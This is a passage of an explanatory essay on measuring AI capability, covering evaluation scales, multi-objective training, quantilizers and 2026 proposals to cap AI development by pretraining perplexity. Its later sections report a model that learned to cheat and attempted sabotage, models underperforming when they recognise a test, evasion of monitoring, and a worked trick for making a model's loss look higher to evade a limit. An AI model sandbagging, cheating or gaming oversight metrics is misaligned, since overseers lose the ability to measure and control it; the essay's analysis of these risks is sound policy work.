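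Fourati's final measure is the mean of these averages for all values of p from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-4 from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati used an earlier total for GPT-5, one point higher.)

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using 1% of full marks instead would give about 39% from the same test results. The measure would also be a strange target for developers, because raising memory storage from zero to 1% would increase the geometric mean from 16% to about 39%, but the plain average by only a tenth of a point.

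Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. Those scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit and easier puzzles would have produced a different match. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and suggests looking at the whole curve of averages as p changes.

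### Predicting success from the demands of a task

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate questions and AI models on the same 18 scales instead of giving each model a total score. This makes it possible to compare what a question requires with what a model can do. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it.

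First, GPT-4o uses a written guide to each scale to rate every question from 0, if the question does not need the ability, to 5 or more. Suppose Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues annotated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way. On a sample, GPT-4o's levels had an average correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on.

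The researchers then give the questions to a model and plot its success rate against the level of demand, one scale at a time. At each level they leave out any question that is more demanding on another scale, since the model might fail it for a different reason. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should correctly answer about half of the questions at that level and more of the easier ones.

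The simplest way to predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly is to compare the model's abilities with the question's demands. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. For more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a program made of many decision trees on each model's past successes and failures. Its inputs are the question's 18 demand levels and how hard the answer is to guess.

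Accuracy here means how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. The program scored 84% on familiar kinds of question, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks, averaged over 15 models with more weight given to the stronger ones. A rival method, which trained an AI model on the text of the questions, also scored 84% on familiar kinds of question but only 79% on new tasks. It needed 300 hours on a specialised chip for each model, while the program's decision trees took four seconds on an ordinary processor.

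Unlike an average score, an ability on these scales does not depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would lower its score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Testing more models would not change its ability either, whereas it can change the results of a factor analysis. The scales may also explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same method, one model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one.

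Zhou and colleagues describe the abilities they measure as lying on a ratio scale, which seems too strong. The levels come from written descriptions, and nothing guarantees that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, or that a 4 in one ability equals a 4 in another. This doesn't affect the decision trees, which use only the order of the levels. In practice, the questions were already too easy for some models in early 2025. A few abilities scored above 5, where there were few questions to test them, so testing today's models would require harder questions.

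Dhar and colleagues, who want to measure generality instead of intelligence, also plot success against difficulty. They then reduce the curve to one number by dividing 1 by the spread of a system's successes along it. This number is not enough on its own, because by their formula a system that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder is about 2.8 times as general as one that solves every task up to difficulty 4.

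### Choosing an AI system for a job

A profile could be most useful to an employer, because the job can determine which abilities matter. To test this idea, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) built on Zhou's method in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They profiled six AI systems from Google and OpenAI using 19,535 annotated benchmark questions, and surveyed 410 employees in fields ranging from warehouses to customer service. Each employee chose the five activities most important to their job from a list of 18. For each one, they designed an imaginary robot helper by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most.

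Prunty and colleagues score a system for an activity by averaging its abilities, weighted by the employees' points. The user has to choose a value for p, the same parameter as in Fourati's formula, which sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. An employer might choose a high p for a job where one outstanding skill is enough and a low p where any weakness would be serious.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash second. Using other values of p changed the winner for only one activity, at the most extreme setting. An employer choosing the best of these six systems could therefore have used a single overall score. The activities mostly needed the same core abilities, including planning, language and memory, and the systems had similar strengths and weaknesses. However, all three OpenAI systems were small models, so the result is weak evidence about closely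 matched rivals. The order of the four weaker systems depended on the activity. GPT-4o mini, for example, did relatively well at building rapport.

The profile was more useful for deciding which work to give to AI. All six systems were strong in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weak in reasoning about objects and how to use them. But the survey measured how important each ability is to a job, not how much of it the job requires, so the profile cannot show whether a system is good enough. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose what to try out. They have not yet compared the scores with results at work. They also tested the models without the tools and external memory that companies often add, which can make up for some weaknesses.

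### The OECD's levels and the case against one goal

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a profile of AI capabilities for governments in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025). It has nine scales, including language, creativity, vision and handling objects. Each scale has five levels with written descriptions, and the fifth corresponds to full human ability. The first ratings covered systems available in late 2024 and put AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

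An education minister can understand "level 3 in language" by reading its description, but a score of 150 on Epoch's index is harder to interpret. However, the levels are ordinal, so an average across the nine scales would have no clear meaning. Each scale also has only five levels, so a system could improve a great deal without reaching the next one.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the field should give up its single goal as well as its single score. They think the word AGI creates a false impression of agreement, because researchers use it to mean different things. Vague goals also make claims hard to refute. And a definition that looks technical can hide a choice about values, as when OpenAI defined AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers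 to pursue many specific scientific, engineering and social goals. If the field needs something to unite it, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer the complaint about vagueness, because their definition is specific enough to test. It still depends on a choice about values, since they decided to include musical judgement and leave out physical skill. A specific goal can also be a bad one. Topping a particular leaderboard is a specific goal, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise researchers for pursuing it. They are wary even of ARC-AGI, whose makers hoped to encourage more varied research, because it has become another score to chase.

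### Training on several objectives

In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, a system receives a separate reward for each objective. The simplest way to combine the rewards is to add them with fixed weights, as in a breeder's selection index, but some sensible compromises never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights.

Suppose a care robot has two patients who live far apart. It can spend ten hours with Ann and none with Bo, ten with Bo and none with Ann, or four with each, losing two hours to travel. If the weight is w on Ann's time and 1 − w on Bo's, the first plan scores 10w and the second 10(1 − w). At least one of these is 5 or more, while the shared plan always scores 4, so no choice of weights makes the robot visit both.

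A different rule can select the shared plan. If the robot's reward is the number of hours given to the patient who gets less, the shared plan scores 4 and the others score 0. The result also depends on whether the hours are averaged across days before the rule is applied. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose between Ann and Bo gives each of them an average of five hours a day, which looks better than four, but every day one patient sees nobody. The designers have to decide whether they want fairness every day or only in the long run.

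The rule about the neglected patient produces a single number again, so an ordinary learning system could maximise it. Keeping the objectives separate is more useful when people don't yet know what they will want. A robot that has learned all three plans can switch as soon as Ann's health gets worse, while one trained on a single combined reward might need retraining. But with many objectives, hardly any plan can be ruled out, because one plan is seldom at least as good as another on all of them.

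### Limits and minimum standards

Developers can also maximise one objective while keeping the others within limits, for instance by making deliveries as fast as possible with no more than one crash per million kilometres. A common training method subtracts a penalty for breaking the limit. The program raises the penalty while the crash rate is above the limit and lowers it while the rate is below. The penalty is a weight that the program finds, so people set only the limit, which is often easier than deciding how many minutes a crash is worth.

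Limits can also apply to the metric itself. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on several reward models at once. They estimated the score on each reward model above which higher scores no longer meant better text, and used constraints to keep the scores below that limit. This improved the results, but the researchers needed a separate measure of quality to find the limits, just as the employer who pays for one kind of effort needs some information about the other.

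A minimum standard protects a quality only as well as people can measure it. Suppose an engineer tests the safety of 1,000 designs, with some error, and builds the fastest one that passes. If faster designs tend to be less safe, that design is more likely than the others that passed to have done so by luck. Making a design safer after it passes doesn't improve its result, so developers have a reason to stop at the threshold, as Chicago's teachers did with pupils who had reached the required score. Too many standards can also leave no designs to choose from. If half of all designs meet each of ten unrelated standards, only one in 1,024 meets them all.

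### Choosing a good option instead of the best

Suppose a program scores a million plans of the kind that people ordinarily make. A maximiser carries out the plan with the highest score. A *quantilizer*, which Taylor (2016) introduced in *Quantilizers*, picks a plan at random from a top fraction, such as the best 1%. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a plan picked at random from the whole set scores 50 on average, the quantilizer's plan averages 99.5, and the maximiser's plan scores 100.

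The quantilizer scores half a point lower, but because it picks at random from a hundredth of the plans, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it would be in a random draw from all of them. If one plan in a million is disastrous but gets the top score by mistake, the maximiser will choose it every time, and the quantilizer at most once in 10,000. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of a randomly drawn plan, for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. Choosing the best of n answers from an AI model limits risk in a similar way.

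This guarantee depends on ordinary plans being safe. It also weakens with repetition, because a system that takes a one-in-10,000 risk 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. The guarantee also limits what the system can achieve. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a disease, the quantilizer will choose such a plan at most once in ten million attempts. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people already do fairly well, and are of little help to a company that wants results far beyond what people have achieved. Somebody also has to choose the fraction, and a smaller one allows more ambitious plans but weakens the guarantee.

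### Whether one reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defends the single objective, proposing that maximising one reward in a rich enough environment could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that seeks only food has to see nuts, climb trees, remember its hiding places and take account of other squirrels. The paper's example from AI is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi from a reward for winning and developed its own openings and tactics without a separate reward for each.

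If Silver and colleagues are right, optimising a single reward can create many abilities instead of damaging them, but only abilities that help to earn that reward. A squirrel has no reason to leave nuts for its neighbours, and a chatbot rewarded for pleasing people will learn honesty only as far as honesty pleases them. The hypothesis is about where abilities come from, so it could be true even if most rewards that people write down have bad side effects.

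Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They point out that animals have several drives, such as hunger, thirst and fear, and argue that systems with several rewards would adapt better when priorities change. They also consider a single reward dangerous, because a powerful system would pursue it even when this harmed things the reward leaves out. Silver and colleagues had noted that one reward can combine several objectives with weights. That answers part of the objection, but designers must then choose the weights before training, and as Ann and Bo's robot shows, a weighted sum cannot produce every compromise.

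Whether a single reward could represent a person's goals at all is a mathematical question, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) answer it in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They prove that maximising a sum of rewards over time, possibly with later rewards counting for less, can represent a set of preferences exactly when it meets five conditions:

- For any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
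- Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Mixing A and B with the same chance of a third outcome does not change which is preferred.
- No outcome is so important that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.
- Preferences fit together over time in a particular way. In the simplest case, a coin toss between "X, then A" and "B" is exactly as good as one between "X, then B" and "A".

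Many reasonable goals break one of these conditions. Someone who refuses to rank a good doctor against a good engineer breaks the first, and someone who puts safety before any amount of money breaks the fourth. A limit on risk can break the third. Suppose a delivery company accepts at most a 1% chance of a crash and wants to deliver as many parcels as it can within that limit. Its van can deliver 50 parcels on route A with no risk, or 100 on route B with a 2% risk, so the company chooses A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the van takes the chosen route or a third route, where it delivers 10 parcels with no risk. If the company chooses A, the van delivers 30 parcels on average. If it chooses B, the van delivers 55 on average and the risk falls to 1%, so the company switches to B.

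Defenders of a single reward can call this company inconsistent and say it should put a price on crashes. Its managers can reply that a 1% limit is what they want. The theorem does not settle who is right. It proves only that a suitable reward exists for some goals, and finding that reward may be very hard. Even if a person's goals met all five conditions, the reward an engineer wrote down could leave out most of those goals.

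### The price of several numbers

Two companies with equally good AI models can both truthfully advertise a lead when there are ten scores to choose from. If chance alone decided each score, both would lead on at least one ability 99.8% of the time. A single index at least prevents companies from choosing which score to advertise. Profiles also take more work. Zhou and colleagues had to write 18 detailed guides and obtain nearly 290,000 annotations, and each employee Prunty and colleagues surveyed spent about half an hour on the questionnaire.

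Choosing between systems also requires weighting the measures in their profiles. Suppose a hospital can buy only one of two systems for reading scans. The first is right 95% of the time and takes ten minutes per scan, while the second is right 93% of the time and takes one minute. If the hospital buys the second, it has decided that saving nine minutes per scan matters more than avoiding two extra mistakes in every hundred scans, even if nobody wrote that down. The hospital still has to make this decision when it has a profile of each system, but the staff can make it knowingly. A hospital with fewer emergencies might look at the same figures and buy the slower, more accurate system.

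## Proposals to limit AI development by one number

A law that applies only to powerful AI models needs a rule for deciding which models count, and the simplest rule uses a single number. Legislators first chose *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, and using it doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is.

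But developers keep learning to get the same results from less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates, which suggest that the compute needed falls roughly threefold to fourfold a year. At threefold, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, far below the threshold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a rougher and much higher estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, for developers catching up with a level that others have already reached. At that rate, a threshold would weaken as much in one year as it would in two and a half to nearly four years at the threefold rate. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but these estimates differ too much to show how fast they should lower it.

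Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI largely assume models improve because developers make them bigger, but companies have begun to improve them in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before answering.

### Pretraining loss and perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. During *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, it learns to give every possible next token a probability. *Pretraining loss* is low when the tokens that actually come next had high probabilities:

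loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. In this case it is 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss *log-perplexity* because it is the logarithm of perplexity.

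A good predictor can also compress text by using short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. The three tokens above would need one, two and three bits.

### OpenAI's case for perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case for this measure. He thinks that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a vast amount of text. He argues that prediction often requires understanding. For example, a model can reliably predict what follows "48 × 17 =" only if it has memorised the answer or can multiply. As its predictions improve, a model should therefore gain abilities that nobody specifically trained.

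Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements, and 杨 (2026) summarises them for the Chinese technology site DoNews in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. The third column of the table gives the typical (geometric average) probability of the correct token, calculated from the loss assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
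| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to problems that researchers had worked on for years |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects models in the last row to have "further transformative capabilities", but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current ways of checking a model's behaviour to become less reliable, and models to become more aware of being tested. He therefore proposes *common limits*, "based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

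A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits that change over time. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but unlike an IQ score, it comes from a single kind of test. They did not propose a first limit, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

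Perplexity avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds. If a developer learns to train an equally good model with a third of the compute, the compute figure falls but the perplexity stays the same. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, preferred perplexity to compute for this reason but wasn't sure it was the right measure. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) credits perplexity with tracking progress well while many benchmarks became obsolete.

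Pachocki concedes several weaknesses. Companies measure loss on different texts, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond directly to any practical task, and step-by-step reasoning can make a model much more capable without lowering it. Some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's text were 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error, and a further fall to 0.68 would remove half of the rest. If the lowest possible loss were 0.30, the same two falls would remove only about a quarter and a sixth. Equal falls in loss therefore need not be equal gains in ability, so a regulator could not space its limits just by subtracting 0.05 each time.

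### The acceleration since early 2026

METR, which measures AI models' time horizons, examined OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). All were tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase, and OpenAI had kept that text out of training. In the best-fitting pair of straight lines, loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the faster rate, a developer would take less than five months to get from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70, compared with almost three years at the slower rate.

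When Caputo was writing, in early 2025, a common worry was that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the data as evidence that it was not. But pretraining at OpenAI seems to have barely progressed for a long time. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses.

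There are reasons to be careful with the sharp bend in early 2026. OpenAI admits that the amount of test text was small. It also changed its *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. The change came well before 2026, so it can't easily explain the bend, but it could distort the earlier line. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as possible but unlikely.

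The test text also came entirely from one company's codebase. A developer who added more code of a similar kind to the training data could lower the loss on this text without improving the model's predictions of anything else. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) had already criticised reporting one perplexity figure for a mixture of texts, and introduced a test that covers 546 domains. The bend in OpenAI's curve would be more convincing if it also appeared for medical papers, novels and legal contracts.

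### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but he objects to basing a limit on it.

His first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes later. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that OpenAI made o1, o3 and GPT-5 by further training pretrained models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. This training dramatically improved the models' reasoning but could not change their pretraining loss, which was measured before it began.

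oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The third column is Anthropic's internal capability index, and the last is the public index from Epoch AI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
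| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by about 20 points on either index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet it scores below o1 and o3 on both indexes, and no change of scale could reverse that order. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

Epoch's figures are a useful but only partly independent check on Anthropic's. *Epoch AI*, an unofficial reference page, describes Anthropic's index as an adaptation of Epoch's that takes most of its models from Epoch's public data and uses mostly private benchmarks. It also warns against directly comparing scores from the two indexes. The two indexes rank these four models in the same order, and Epoch's 90% confidence intervals for GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 do not overlap.

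Loss can therefore be a poor measure of progress for years at a time. Epoch's index rose by 27 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while loss hardly changed. Epoch also finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Someone watching OpenAI's loss would have seen no acceleration until early 2026.

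Pachocki could reply that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a pretrained model already has, so limiting loss would still limit what developers could eventually achieve. There may be such a limit, but nobody has shown where it is for a given loss. When OpenAI finished pretraining the model behind GPT-4o, nobody could have told from its loss that further training would produce something as capable as o3.

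Kaplan also worries that under a limit, developers who could not lower the loss any further would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. That could make AI more dangerous, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat, and the model that learned this in Anthropic's experiment went on to attempt sabotage. The limit might still slow developers down, because they would have to pay much more for the same progress if reinforcement learning is as inefficient as the Oxford essay's title claims.

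### How developers could get round a limit

Finally, Kaplan objects that developers can change the loss figure by how they set up training or format the test. Companies normally try to lower their loss, but under a limit they would want it to look higher. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.68 and the minimum allowed is 0.70. Its developer could make the model spread 5% of its probability evenly over all possible tokens. Each correct token would then get about 95% of its former probability, which would raise the loss by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to 0.73. The most likely token would nearly always stay the same, and the developer could remove the 5% after the test.

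An inspector with full access to the model would probably catch such a crude trick. A subtler developer could pretrain the model without the kind of text that the test uses and teach the model about it later by reinforcement learning.

Even honest companies can get different figures from equally good models. For example, two models might predict the same page equally well, each with −ln p adding up to 1,200 over all the tokens. If one company's tokenizer cuts the page into 1,200 tokens and the other's cuts it into 1,600, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, David Manheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any fixed limit. Defenders of the proposal replied that this is easy to adjust for, and dividing the total by the number of characters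 instead of tokens would give both companies in the example the same figure. But oaoage reports that each company measures its loss on its own code, so for now outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves.

In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it must be easy to make perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities a company cares about. Manheim agreed that a company could deliberately worsen its score, but thought a pretrained model's loss was harder to game than most other plausible metrics. A company could similarly lower its score on a capability index by training a model to fail some of the benchmarks. A model that recognises a test might even underperform without being told to.

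### One measure or several

A limit on loss and a limit on a capability index would stop different models. Of the four OpenAI models in Kaplan's comparison, a rule against losses below 0.90 would have stopped only GPT-4.5. A rule against scores above 140 on Anthropic's index would have allowed GPT-4.5 and stopped o1 and o3, which were more capable. Only GPT-4o would have passed both rules. Using several measures makes it harder to get round the limits by switching methods, but each additional measure needs its own threshold and inspectors.

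Kaplan wants to track several things, including overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three related measures for the public: how much of a company's AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Kaplan worries about AI systems that improve themselves without human oversight. These measures relate much more directly to that danger than a model's loss does, since the loss would be the same whether or not people had supervised the training.

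But outsiders would find these measures harder to check. Loss comes from running a fixed program on a fixed text, so two inspectors with the same pretrained model should get the same answer. Measuring how much AI speeds up research requires judgement and access to company secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult this is even with unusual access. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

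In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting all the compute a company spends on making AI more capable, rather than the compute used for each model. This would cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Unlike a threshold for each model or a limit on loss, it would also restrict the experiments that lead to more efficient training. Lorica and Stein-Perlman note that companies waiting at a limit on their models could keep finding better training methods, and progress might then jump when the limit was lifted.

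Under this proposal, officials would have to decide what counts as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that the simplest definition would include everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one so that companies can still use compute for safety research and some other purposes, but every exemption gives companies a reason to relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI.

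Any temporary limit also needs a test for when to lift it. Pachocki's example, a successor to today's monitors, would need a standard for deciding whether the new monitors worked well enough. Stein-Perlman doubts that researchers will soon be able to get strong evidence that continuing is safe. A company waiting to resume training would have a strong incentive to choose an easy standard, so the measure of safety would become a target too.
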